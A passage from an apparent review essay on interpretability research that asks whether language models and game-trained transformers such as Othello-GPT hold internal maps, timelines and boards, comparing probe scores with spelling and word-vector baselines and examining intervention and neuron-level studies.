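| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

Spelling alone accounts for about two-thirds of the raw score on world places, because letter fragments indicate a name's language, and the language often indicates the region. Spelling also gives clues to when people lived, since names change over the centuries. For both world and US places, the probes still recover most of what spelling leaves unexplained, so Llama-2 adds information that the letters do not supply.

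New York differs from the other datasets because the name of a school or a housing project often contains a borough or a street number. Spelling alone predicts location there with an R² of 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.37). The smallest Llama-2 scores below that interval and the largest scores within it. Better use of the cues in the names could equally explain the large model's lead on this dataset, which Gurnee and Tegmark had taken as a hint that bigger models might eventually form detailed maps of individual cities.

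The floor for songs, films and books is low, but it might be higher with a different split. The released split puts all works by one creator in either the training set or the test set, so a spelling predictor cannot use what it learned from some of a band's titles, for example, to predict the others.

### Static vectors for the same names

Spelling is a weak baseline because it contains no information about how people use a name. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested static word vectors on the world places and the historical figures. It replaced the activations for each name with the average of its words' vectors and kept the same type of probe and the same split. With three standard sets of vectors, R² was between 0.50 and 0.59 for coordinates and between 0.42 and 0.57 for year of death.

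These scores are slightly below Garg's spelling floors of 0.61 and 0.60. The comparison is rough, because Garg chose the best of several predictors, some of them nonlinear, and Barenholtz had to leave out names with no word in the vocabulary. But it suggests that averaged word vectors are not much harder to beat as a baseline than spelling.

Barenholtz looked for words whose vectors resemble those of place names at each end of the map. Names of places further east were closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", and names of places further west were closer to American universities such as UCLA and Purdue. Southern names were closer to "mozambican" and "dengue". None of these words gives a location, but a probe can predict longitude and latitude moderately well from a weighted sum of many such similarities.

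Barenholtz ran his own probes on Llama-2-7B and got an R² of 0.88 for both coordinates and 0.78 for year of death, close to the published figures. Most of this lead over static word vectors arises inside the network. When he instead probed the average of a name's token vectors before the first layer, he got 0.53 for latitude, 0.60 for longitude and 0.52 for year of death, about the same as for static vectors. The greater length of Llama-2's activations accounts for little of the lead, because compressing them to 300 numbers, the length of the static vectors, lowered the scores by only 0.01 to 0.02.

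Some of the lead could come from identifying the right place or person. A vector for the word "Paris" mixes the French capital with Paris, Texas, and an average of the vectors for "Carl" and "Sagan" carries little information about the astronomer. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article. Training adjusts each article's vector to predict which other articles are connected to it by links and which words appear around links to it. The table compares all the predictors on only the 89% of places and 63% of people that have these vectors. Those items are easier than the rest, so Llama-2's scores are slightly higher here.

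| Probe input | R², latitude / longitude | Within-country correlation | Median error (km) | R², year of death | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

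On year of death, the article vectors are statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2. On coordinates, they match Pythia and score 0.11 below Llama-2. If the article vectors are the baseline and 1 is the maximum, Llama-2 closes about half of the gap between them for coordinates and a tenth for year of death.

The article vectors match Pythia only on R². Half of Pythia's predictions are within 1,192 kilometres of the right place, but the article vectors' median error is more than twice that. The two measures can differ because R² depends on squared errors, so a few very large misses can cancel out many good predictions. A probe that misses ten places by 10 degrees each has a mean squared error of 100. One that misses nine places by 4 degrees and the tenth by 29 has a mean squared error of 98.5, so the two have almost the same R², although the second is usually much closer. Llama-2's median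 error of 758 kilometres is roughly the distance from London to Zurich, and the article vectors' 2,448 kilometres is roughly the distance from London to Moscow. Both produce a recognisable map of the world, but the article vectors' map is much less precise.

### A high score without any order inside countries

R² also depends much more on getting a place's country right than on locating the place within that country. Barenholtz calculated the score of a predictor that is given each place's true country and returns the average coordinates of that country's places in the training data. Although this predictor would put Marseille and Lille at the same point, its R² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than for any probe.

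The arithmetic behind this is simple. For a predictor that always gives the right group mean,

R² = 1 − (variance within groups) / (total variance)

Suppose latitudes have a standard deviation of 20 degrees across the world but only 4 degrees within a typical country. A predictor that assigns every place its country's mean latitude then has an R² of 1 − 16/400, or 0.96. A probe can therefore score very well without any information about where in the country a place is.

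To see whether the probes had such information, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predictions and the true coordinates, then correlated the remainders. A predictor with only country membership would score 0. On places with GloVe vectors (one of the three sets of static word vectors), Llama-2-7B scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. The difference is real, but a probe with a correlation of 0.35 still locates places within a country poorly. Llama-2's ordering within countries is so noisy that the probe improves without it. When Barenholtz replaced each prediction with the average prediction for the place's true country, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude.

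He concludes that most of Llama-2's advantage consists of sorting places into the right country, which richer word associations would also improve. Places in one country share a language, a currency and institutions, so their names appear near similar words in text.

However, the correlation of 0.35 probably understates the within-country information in Llama-2. A probe trained on the whole world can reduce its squared error mostly by getting countries right, and picking up the weak signals within them helps little. Barenholtz also removed everything from the activations that a linear predictor could derive from the country, and trained a new probe on the remainder. The within-country correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53. Also removing the part that static word vectors could predict lowered them only to 0.46 and 0.39, so most of this finer ordering is not simply copied from the word vectors.

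When Barenholtz removed the country information in the same experiment, the probe's overall R² fell from 0.88 to 0.01 or less. R² would fall sharply even for a model that stored every coordinate exactly, because country membership predicts about 96% of the variance in latitude. Without it, a probe can explain at most the other 4%.

Gurnee and Tegmark's US dataset tests probes within a single country. A probe on Llama-2-7B reaches an R² of 0.80 there, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.9 between predicted and true positions. A probe can use the state to estimate a place's position, as it can use the country on the world map, and names like "Iowa's Dallas County" include the state, which helps explain why spelling alone reaches an R² of 0.46. Still, the activations distinguish places inside the US far better than the world probe's results suggest. This ability seems to weaken at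 finer scales, and for New York neighbourhoods the published probes do no better than spelling alone.

Barenholtz runs the same analysis on dates, with centuries in place of countries, but the result is less informative. A predictor given the century in which someone died has an R² of 1.00 after rounding. Death years spread evenly over a century have a standard deviation of 29 years, while the whole dataset has one of around 450, and 1 − (29/450)² is 0.996. Barenholtz acknowledges that these groups come from the target itself. Unlike a country, which doesn't directly specify a latitude, a century is a coarse date that gives the answer to within 100 years. A model that sorts people into the right centuries therefore already has a large part of a timeline.

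Llama-2 does not date people especially well either. For people who have GloVe vectors, its median error is 95 years, compared with 133 for Pythia and 175 for GloVe. Within a single century, its predictions correlate with the true dates at only 0.12, as one would expect when the typical error is about a century.

### Held-out continents and periods

If a probe reads a map from the model, it should work for regions missing from the probe's training data. Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time, which kept neighbouring countries in the training set. Barenholtz left out one continent at a time, which made it harder for the probe to use regional similarities.

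Every probe had a negative R² over all held-out places, meaning that its predictions were worse than the average of the true coordinates. The R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude with Llama-2-7B, −0.52 and −0.89 with GloVe, and −0.03 and −0.68 with the article vectors. When its training data excluded the Americas, the Llama-2 probe misplaced a typical American location by about 150 degrees of longitude. Its best result was the latitude of places in Asia, with a median error of 6.5 degrees.

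This is a harsh test, and a model with a good map might also fail it. A linear probe trained without labels from west of Europe and Africa has to extend its scale far beyond its training data. Longitude is badly suited to this because it jumps from 180 to −180 degrees in the middle of the Pacific. A model could store positions on a globe, or distances from well-known cities, and so have a sensible map that no linear probe could extend to a new continent. The two measures also respond differently to large misses. The proximity error only ranks a prediction against those for other places, so it can never exceed 1, while R² has no lower limit and falls steeply.

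Both experiments are consistent with nearby places having similar activations and the probe learning from its labels where each region belongs. They make it hard to argue that Llama-2 represents latitude and longitude as two straight axes that a probe only has to find, but they do not distinguish overlapping regional associations from a map in an unfamiliar coordinate system.

The language models do better on dates. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods with about the same number of people and left one period at a time out of the training data. Llama-2-7B had an R² of 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while GloVe had −0.11, Word2Vec −0.16 and the article vectors −0.27. For people who died between 1600 and 1814, a period left out of both probes' training data, the median error was 97 years with Llama-2 and 183 with GloVe.

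An R² of 0.19 is low, and the first and last periods again require the probe to extrapolate beyond its training range. But the article vectors, which had matched Llama-2 on year of death when the test people came from familiar periods, did worst of all here. Llama-2's information about dates therefore seems to be arranged differently from the associations in the article vectors, in a way that generalizes somewhat better to unfamiliar periods. Gurnee and Tegmark's own results support this, since leaving out a century hardly increased their probes' errors. These results are the best evidence in either study for something like a timeline.

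### What the language model adds

A defender of language models could reply that Llama-2-7B still locates places about three times as precisely as the article vectors and orders them better within countries. It is also an old and small model by current standards, and Barenholtz accepts that much larger models, about which people make the strongest claims, might do better on the tests that Llama-2 fails. This reply supports the claim that language models contain more information about location than fixed word associations do, at least the ones Barenholtz tried. It does not show that the extra information takes the form of a map, because better associations would also improve the score. Barenholtz also accepts that his comparison cannot rule out that the advantage is of a different kind, and he does not claim that language models lack world models.

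Another reply is that the article vectors have an unfair advantage. Someone has already matched each name to the right article, whereas Llama-2 has to infer from a few tokens which Paris or which Alexander the name refers to. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, as the datasets do, and use its links as well as its text. An article about a village usually links to its district and its country, so Wikipedia's editors have already partly sorted places by location. However, Llama-2 was trained on two trillion tokens, far more text than English Wikipedia contains.

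The unfairness matters when comparing static vectors with a language model. Static vectors perform worse, and averaged word vectors, which have no such help, are far behind. The reply therefore defends the claim that Llama-2 does substantial processing when it connects a name to the right place or person. But it doesn't justify inferring a map from a high R². To challenge that inference, Barenholtz needs only one example of fixed associations producing a high score, however they were attached to the right article.

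A defender can also question the contrast between statistics and representation. Word statistics encode geography because the same storms and governments affect neighbouring towns, so people write about those towns together. Vectors that capture these patterns therefore carry real information about where towns are. On this view, Barenholtz's finding of geography in word vectors does not explain away the geography in language models.

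Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, give this reply a mathematical basis. They show that the frequency with which two months occur together in text depends only on the time between them, so January and March co-occur about as often as June and August. A table of such frequencies has the form

M(i, j) = f(i − j)

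with the difference counted around the year. The basic patterns in any table of this form are waves. If months that are close together co-occur more, the slowest wave is usually the strongest, and it assigns to month j the coordinates

(cos(2πj/12), sin(2πj/12))

which are 12 evenly spaced points on a circle. Word vectors are compressed versions of such tables, so the months form a circle in them too. Karkada and colleagues prove that symmetries of this kind govern the geometry of word vectors, and they find that the predictions match large language models. They extend the account to the smooth line formed by historical years and to the coordinates that linear probes can read from city names.

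They also deleted every sentence in which two months occur together, and the geometry survived in vectors of moderate length. They prove that this should happen when some hidden variable controls which words occur together. For months, that variable could be the time of year, which also determines how often each month appears near "snow" or "harvest". The circle therefore reflects a fact about the world that influences a great deal of text, and it doesn't depend on direct comparisons between months. The word "superficial" describes such statistics poorly.

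This preserves the claim that language models represent space and time in a modest sense, since their activations vary systematically with real locations and dates because the training text did. But the same is true of a fixed table of word vectors, which does no computation. Anyone who defends the Llama-2 map this way must accept that Word2Vec has a map too, and can no longer use the probe scores to show that language models have learned more than word statistics.

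## Changing the decoded board to see whether the moves follow

Probes can read the board from Othello-GPT's activations, but the network might choose its moves by rules that don't use the board. The board could then be decodable only because the information that helps predict legal moves, such as which squares lie next to an opponent's disc, also helps predict the position.

In an intervention, researchers change the part of the activations that the probe reads, leave the list of moves alone and let the network finish its computation. If the network uses the decoded board, it should now predict moves that are legal on the edited board. A change in the output is not enough on its own, because any large disturbance would cause one.

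### Flipping one disc in Othello-GPT

Suppose Black opens with C5, which turns D5 black. White can then play C4, C6 or E6. If D5 were still white, C6 would be illegal, because it traps only the disc on D5, but B5, D3 and F5 would become legal. An edit that flips D5 to white in the network's activations should therefore remove one legal move and add three, none of them on D5 itself.

Li and colleagues made edits of this kind with their nonlinear probes. They ran a partial game through Othello-GPT and paused after an early layer. They then calculated a loss L, which measures how far the probe's reading is from the board with one disc flipped, and adjusted the activations x at the latest move in the direction that reduces this loss:

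x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

where α sets the size of the step. Training a probe uses the same procedure but adjusts the probe's weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the activations change. After several steps, the probe reads the flipped disc and the network continues from the new activations.

A single edit tends not to last, because the next layer also uses activations from earlier positions in the sequence, which still reflect the original board. In one example from Li and colleagues, the next layer changed the disc back. They therefore repeated the edit after each remaining layer, and the network eventually stopped reversing it. Starting after the fourth of the eight layers worked best, because earlier layers did not yet represent the board reliably and editing only the deepest layers left too little computation to change the predicted moves.

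The test used 1,000 edited boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it cannot. For a board with N legal moves, Li and colleagues took the network's N highest-ranked moves and counted as errors both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves left out. The average was 0.12 errors for reachable boards and 0.06 for unreachable ones. Without the edits, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors against the same boards. Every illegal move in the top N displaces a legal one, so a board with any errors has at least two. An average of 0.12 therefore means that the moves were exactly right for at least 94% of the reachable boards.

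The unreachable boards, which include the example above because C5 always flips D5, are the harder test. They cannot have appeared in Othello-GPT's training data, so the model cannot have memorized which moves usually follow them. It could still be applying many narrow rules to familiar patterns of a few squares.

Li and colleagues also flipped each square in turn and measured how much this lowered the probability of a given move. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always those that made the move legal. When a move captured discs along two lines, breaking one line did not rule it out, which is correct because the other line still made it legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered as well, as expected of a network that imitates strong players.

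### Adding a vector for each disc

Gradient steps through a nonlinear probe are hard to interpret, since they might change much more than the disc in question. Nanda and colleagues replaced them with a single addition at each layer:

x′ = x + α p

where p is the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square. Adding the "mine" direction flips an opponent's disc, and adding the "empty" direction erases a disc, which no move in Othello can do. The table shows the average number of errors, counted as before.

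| Edit | No edit | Gradient steps | Vector addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The simpler edit worked at least as well, so the original success probably did not depend on an elaborate change found by gradient descent. The result also supports the claim that the network itself uses the relative code. Nanda and colleagues also subtracted the direction for "flipped by the latest move" from a disc that had just flipped. Errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49, so this direction affects the moves too, though less reliably.

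In the second half of the game, Othello-GPT often ranks the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the one where the whole board becomes decodable, which suggests that it has another way to find them. Edits to the decoded board still worked on 1,000 positions from this half, with an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit. A successful edit shows that the decoded board can determine the moves, but it doesn't rule out the network also finding them another way.

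Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time. They took a position with two possible next moves, gave the network the game with one of them, and changed its activations to match the board the other move would have produced. The edit worked if the network's scores for the following move resembled those it gave when it actually received the other move. On average over 50 games, edits worked in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to the last two layers appeared to have no effect, although linear probes decoded the board from those layers with 99.5% accuracy. A network can therefore use its representation of the board in the middle layers and still carry an almost perfect copy in the last layers that no longer affects its moves.

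### Removing chess pieces

In chess, Karvonen found the piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square. He did this in 5,000 positions, sampled five moves from each and checked whether they were legal on a board without the piece. For the 16-layer network, the share of legal moves rose from 40.5% without the edit to 92.0% with it, and for the 8-layer network from 41.0% to 90.4%. The edits also blurred the positions of other pieces. When he tried a range of edit strengths for each position and kept one that produced legal moves, the share rose to about 98%, which is an upper bound because he chose the strength by its result.

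This test is easier to pass than the Othello one. The unedited network fails mostly by moving the missing piece, so an edit that only suppressed that piece's moves would score well even if the network did not use the board to choose moves. But Karvonen also measured legality on the original board, where 14.6% of the edited 16-layer network's moves were illegal, often because it moved another piece onto the vacated square, compared with 8.0% on the edited board. At least 6.6% of its moves were therefore legal only if the piece was gone, which suppression alone would not produce.

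His results for edits to single layers of the smaller network are further evidence against suppression.

| Layer edited | Legal on the edited board (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 23.0 |
| 3 | 47.6 |
| 4 | 73.4 |
| 5 | 85.5 |
| 6 | 77.2 |
| 7 | 56.8 |
| 8 | 42.5 |

The edit works best when several layers remain to process it, as it would if those layers used the board to choose a move. It does almost nothing at the last layer, just before the network calculates its scores. If the probe's direction simply lowered the score of moves by that piece, the edit should work well there.

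The network's estimate of playing strength also affects its moves. Karvonen started games with 20 random moves, after which a probe classified the players as weak in 99.4% of positions. The 16-layer network scored 16.7% against the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish. Adding a direction for high skill raised this to 43.2%. The direction was calculated from the average difference between activations in strong and weak players' games. The network had apparently inferred from the random opening that the players were weak, and imitated them.

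In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) added a control that the earlier studies lacked, comparing edits along the probe's direction with edits along random vectors of the same length. They made about 500,000 edits to a 12-layer network trained on human games. The network's first choice stayed the same after 98.75% of the random edits but only 0.05% of the probe edits, so the size of the disturbance cannot explain the effect. After the probe edits, the network gave 88.8% of its probability to moves that were legal without the piece, compared with 41.0% for an unedited network. Suppression could still explain the 88.8%, because removing the probability of the missing piece's moves and rescaling the rest would bring the legal share close to 100%.

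One of Davis and colleagues' examples is harder to explain that way. White has a pawn on e4, Black has just played a pawn to d5, and the network gives 75.8% of its probability to capturing it. Davis and colleagues edited four other squares to put black pawns on d7 and e5 instead of d5 and e7, which left the e4 pawn with no legal move. The network almost stopped moving that pawn and gave 76% of its probability to moving the pawn on d2. The edit didn't change the e4 pawn itself, so the network had to compute that it was blocked. This is only one position. A large test of such indirect edits would be much more convincing than more tests that remove the piece about to move.

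Edits also need the right strength. *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis and Sukthankar, 2025), a short earlier paper on the same kind of network, found that edits at a well-chosen strength succeeded 92% of the time, but that the useful range was narrow and changed over the first few moves. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't use the decoded board, unless the researcher has tried a range of strengths.

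### Chess networks that seem to ignore the board

By contrast, Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, conclude that the decoded board has no causal role in most of the 24 chess networks they trained. They used four training methods and six collections of between 500,000 and 16 million games. Each network has 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers, like the one that Davis and colleagues edited. However, their evidence is indirect, and they did not edit the board.

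If a network computes its moves from the decoded board, positions where the probe makes errors should also produce illegal moves. Balogh and Jelasity had an opponent play White and always choose the legal move that made the probe's error largest. The network played Black, and the attack succeeded if the network ever made an illegal move. Against a network trained in the usual way on 10 million random games, the attack succeeded in 54.1% of games, while an opponent playing random legal moves succeeded in 67.3%. The attack did worse than random play against all 12 networks trained on random games.

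That comparison depends on what counts as an invalid reply. Balogh and Jelasity include cases where the network wrongly predicts that the game is over. In an appendix, they report illegal moves separately, and there the attack beats random play against 11 of the 12 networks. For the network above, the figures are 13.4% for the attack and 9.3% for random play, even though the attack's games averaged 44 moves rather than 107, which gave the network fewer chances to make a mistake. The attack is still weak, since one that searches directly for illegal replies succeeds far more often, but the probe's errors do seem to have some connection with illegal moves.

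Even a network that uses its board might not show a strong connection, because the attack maximises the error across all 64 squares, and misreading a pawn in one corner need not affect a move in another. Balogh and Jelasity also find that the probe usually decoded the right board when the attack produced an illegal move. In the networks with the most training data, only 2% to 19% of these moves would have been legal on the decoded board. (The paper defines this ratio in two opposite ways, but its argument requires this one.) The network might have ignored a correct board or used it badly.

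Balogh and Jelasity next compared gradients. For the same last-layer activations, they calculated which change would most reduce the probe's error and which would most reduce the error in predicting the next move. They then measured the cosine distance between the two directions, which is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they are at right angles. The averages for the 24 networks were between 0.966 and 1.000. Balogh and Jelasity infer that reading the board and predicting the move rely on independent parts of the activations.

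Almost any two directions in so large a space would give a similar result. In 768 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of

1/√768 ≈ 0.036

A cosine distance of 0.966 is a similarity of 0.034, so even in the most closely aligned network, the pairs look much like random ones. But the average over thousands of unrelated pairs should be much closer to zero than 0.034, so the highest similarities may reflect a slight link.

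Even exactly perpendicular gradients would not show that the board is unused. A network's activations could contain only two numbers, b for the board and m for the move, with a middle layer that calculates m from b and both numbers kept until the end. At the last layer, the probe reads only b and the output depends only on m, so the two gradients are perpendicular. Yet the board completely determines the move, and changing b before the middle layer would change the move.

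Finally, Balogh and Jelasity trained half of their networks to predict moves and report the board at the same time, through a linear probe on the last layer. In networks trained on 500,000 random games with ordinary next-token training, adding the board task raised the probe's accuracy from 84.2% of squares to 98.3%. But the share of legal moves on unseen games went from 96.3% to 96.1%, although there was clear room for improvement. Results for the other datasets were similar.

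This result is harder to dismiss than the gradient result, because a network that chose its moves from the last-layer board should have benefited from a better one. But the training only requires the board to be readable at the end, and a network can meet that requirement without changing how it selects moves. It can copy or translate a board it already has, or calculate one in its last layers.

Joint training also seems to have helped in unfamiliar positions. In games that opened with 60 random moves and continued against a random opponent, the ordinary network trained on 16 million human games made an invalid move in 49.5% of games, compared with 34.3% for its jointly trained counterpart. This compares only one pair of networks, so some of the difference could come from chance variation between training runs.

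### An unused board or a leftover one

All of this evidence concerns probes on the last layer, where the Othello and chess edits also fail. Karvonen's smaller network responds strongly to edits in its fifth layer and hardly at all to edits in its eighth. A researcher who examined only the last layer would conclude that the network does not use its board representation. Each layer adds to the activations, so unless a later layer removes information, it remains after the network has used it. In the network that Davis and colleagues edited, probe accuracy peaked at 95% in layers 7 and 8 and was still 94% after layer 12.

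The probes' labels could also matter. Balogh and Jelasity label pieces as white or black and use one probe for both players' turns. If the networks store pieces as "mine" and "yours", a single linear probe cannot recover their colours, as the Othello results showed. This is probably a smaller problem than the choice of layer. Without joint training, their probes classified between 82% and 97% of squares correctly, and the best of them could hardly have done so if the last layer stored pieces only as "mine" and "yours". Their accuracy on the pieces themselves was lower, however, and fell as games went on.

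The successful edits do not prove that these 24 networks use their boards either. The networks differ in training data and method, and those trained on 500,000 games may well rely on cruder rules than Karvonen's network, which was trained on 16 million. The evidence from Balogh and Jelasity fits both a board that the network never uses and one that it uses in the middle layers but not in later ones.

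Editing the same networks at every layer would help distinguish between these explanations. A researcher could train separate probes for White's and Black's turns, change one square at a time, try several edit strengths, and compare the results with those from random vectors of equal length. The edits would need to block or unblock pieces on other squares, so that suppressing a single piece could not produce the right answer. If a network never uses its board, these edits should do no better than random vectors at any layer. If the last-layer board is left over from earlier use, the edits should work in the middle layers and stop working near the last layer.

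Erasing the board would complement this test. If removing every direction the probes read made ordinary play much less legal when done in the middle layers, but not when done in the last layer, the network would need the board earlier in its computation but not at the end. Erasure can damage other information stored in the same directions, so the experiment would need a control that removes the same number of random directions. Balogh and Jelasity have released their models, so both experiments are possible.

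### Causal tests of space in language models

The evidence that language models use the locations that probes decode is much weaker than the Othello evidence, where editing one square produced a specific new set of legal moves. Gurnee and Tegmark changed the values of individual neurons in Llama-2 that track location or date. Such a test can show that a neuron influences the model's predictions, but not that it works as a coordinate, because changing a neuron that only responds to regional vocabulary would also affect predictions about places in that region.

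A comparable test for cities could change Lisbon's latitude and longitude in the model's activations to Warsaw's, then ask the model which of several other cities is nearest to Lisbon. If the model uses coordinates, its answers should fit the new position and change gradually as that position moves. It should still associate Lisbon with Portuguese and the euro. If it answered "Polish" and "złoty", the edit would have transferred a bundle of associations with Poland. The word-vector results suggest that a location probe may be reading such associations.

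## How Othello-GPT computes its board

Othello-GPT could compute an accurate board with one general procedure that flips discs the same way everywhere, or with many narrow rules that each cover a few squares. The edits to Othello-GPT don't show which it uses, because they change a board that the network has already computed. Several groups have therefore studied its neurons. Othello-GPT is a transformer, and each of its layers has attention heads followed by a block of 2,048 neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the activations and, if the sum is high enough, adds its own fixed vector to them. If that vector points along a probe's direction for "mine" or "yours", the neuron changes the board that the probe decodes.

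### Why the network cannot replay the game

A person following a game from a list of moves would update the board after each move. Othello-GPT can't do this for a whole game, because each layer can use only what the layers before it have computed. If the board after move 20 were ready at the end of the fifth layer, the network could work out the board after move 21 in the sixth layer, move 22 in the seventh and move 23 in the eighth, which is the last. Nanda and colleagues point out that replaying a full game this way would take about 60 layers.

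The network encodes which discs the latest move flipped. The linear probe for flipped discs has an F1 score of 74.8 after the first layer and 94.8 after the fourth, and does best after the sixth. A disc always belongs to whoever last placed or flipped it, so the network could find its colour by looking up the latest move that changed its square, without replaying as much of the game. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to one player's moves, which would suit such a look-up. According to a later study of the neurons, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) identified circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones across the whole board.

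The look-up is circular because each move's flips depend on earlier flips. The early layers therefore have to use estimates, and the rising F1 suggests that later layers improve them.

### A rule for one column

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) argue in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report on the forum LessWrong, that the network builds its board from many independent rules, each limited to a small area. They cannot rule out that it also contains a single compact algorithm.

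*How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a note accompanying the post, explains that empty squares need no such rules because attention heads in the first layer pass along which squares have been played. A second note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, traces one rule for the colours to a neuron in the second layer. The rule involves A4, on the top edge, and the three squares below it, B4, C4 and D4. If the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the neuron pushes all three lower squares towards "yours".

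Suppose Black plays A4 when B4 and C4 are white and D4 is black. The move traps B4 and C4, so both turn black. White moves next, and A4, B4 and C4 are now all "yours" from White's point of view. The rule labels all three correctly without using any disc's colour.

If B4, C4 and D4 are white, E4 is empty, and A4 is legal only because it traps a disc on A5, then playing A4 flips nothing in the column. The three discs should be "mine" for White, but the neuron still fires because B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes all three the wrong way. To get C4 right, the network has to compute whether a black disc closes the line. That disc could be on D4, E4, F4, G4 or H4, with only white discs between it and A4, so A4 flips C4 in five arrangements. A rule based on two squares cannot distinguish these from the arrangements in which C4 stays white. Other rules have to supply the missing conditions and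 outweigh the first one.

The note checked the rule in 50 games. In 37, B4 and C4 were both "yours" after A4. In six, one of the two squares was empty and the neuron did not fire. For B4, the note traced this to a first-layer neuron that blocks the second-layer neuron when A4 comes before B4 in the move list. It did not trace how the network checks C4. In the other seven games, at least one of the two discs was "mine" and the neuron fired incorrectly, but the network always corrected the mistake by the fifth layer. In one of these games, the probe gave both discs as "yours" after the third layer, was undecided after the fourth and gave "mine" after the fifth.

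The neuron was therefore right about B4 and C4 in 37 of the 44 games in which it fired. This is good evidence that the network uses at least one approximate rule and repairs its errors, but much weaker evidence that the whole board comes from such rules. The note began with a single change in the decoded colour of C4, and the rule explained only 20% to 25% of that change. Lin and colleagues also found that the decoded colours of many squares swing back and forth between layers. Many fallible rules adding up would produce such swings, but so could a general procedure that refines its estimates.

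### Neurons that recognise legal moves

The rules are much more exact in the second half of the network, where neurons identify legal moves from the board state. Each line of discs that a move could trap is a separate pattern. A move in a corner could trap one to six discs in each of three directions, which gives 18 patterns. Lin and colleagues count 1,036 patterns for the whole board. In the fifth to seventh layers, neurons that each respond to patterns for a single move cover 75.2% of the patterns with an F1 above 0.99. Lowering the F1 threshold to 0.9 and including neurons that respond to several moves raises the coverage to 90.6%.

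Switching off one of these neurons in the fourth to seventh layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average. Switching one off in the last layer raised the probability by 15%. Lin and colleagues suspect that the last-layer neurons even out the scores, since all legal moves are equally likely in random games.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search for such neurons. They trained a decision tree to predict each neuron's activation from the board, the latest move and the discs it flipped. Each prediction came from a series of at most four yes-or-no tests, such as whether E2 is "yours". In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%). The rest may need longer rules, or may work only in groups. Trees given the board as decoded by probes did about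 as well as trees given the true board, which fits the idea that these neurons use the network's internal representation of the board.

Singh and colleagues then replaced the well-explained neurons in several layers with the outputs of their trees. The network still predicted legal moves accurately, whereas removing the same neurons, or fixing them at their average values, sharply reduced its accuracy. The trees therefore seem to capture most of what matters for legality, even though they can miss up to 30% of a neuron's variance.

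Singh and colleagues ran a finer test of whether a neuron supports a move only when its own pattern makes that move legal. For each square, they chose a target pattern and a control pattern, such as a diagonal and a row. They switched off the neurons for the target pattern and compared positions where only the target was present with positions where only the control was.

| Effect on the move | All 60 squares, target | All 60 squares, control | 48 outer squares, target | 48 outer squares, control |
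|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Falls below 10% of its original probability (% of positions) | 28.7 | 9.4 | 34.4 | 7.9 |
| Falls below 1% of its original probability (% of positions) | 5.8 | 1.5 | 7.7 | 0.8 |

The abstract describes the damage as five to ten times stronger for the target patterns, but that holds only for some measures and only away from the centre. The average fall in probability is about twice as large, and in most target positions the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability. The neurons support the patterns that the trees assign to them, but the network has other ways to predict the same moves.

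The many rules seem to share one representation of the board. Singh and colleagues removed the directions used by a probe with 99.4% accuracy and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe was 33% accurate, which they take to show that the network has no second linear copy of the board. But always answering "empty" would score higher, so the new probe may have been poorly trained.

### One board for several games

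A network that had only collected rules for one game might need a separate internal board for each new set of rules. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) tested this by training eight-layer networks on equal mixtures of two games. In one variant, NoMidFlip, only the two discs at the ends of a trapped line flip, so the game differs from Othello once a player traps three or more discs in a line. In DelFlank, trapped discs disappear, and a player can move to any empty square next to one of their own discs. Iago has the same rules as Othello but scrambles the names of the squares.

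The networks largely shared one board representation between games with different rules. In the mixture of Othello and NoMidFlip, the probe directions for the two games had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in the early and late layers. For Othello and DelFlank it was about 0.67, but edits with one game's directions steered moves in the other game nearly as well as edits with that game's own directions.

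The Iago result is harder to interpret. The similarity was 0.03, no higher than for random directions. After the best possible rotation, it rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way. Chawla and colleagues conclude that the network learned an abstract structure that does not depend on the names of the squares. But a network that had learned the same game twice, in separate parts of its activations, might give the same result, because both copies would have the same internal layout.

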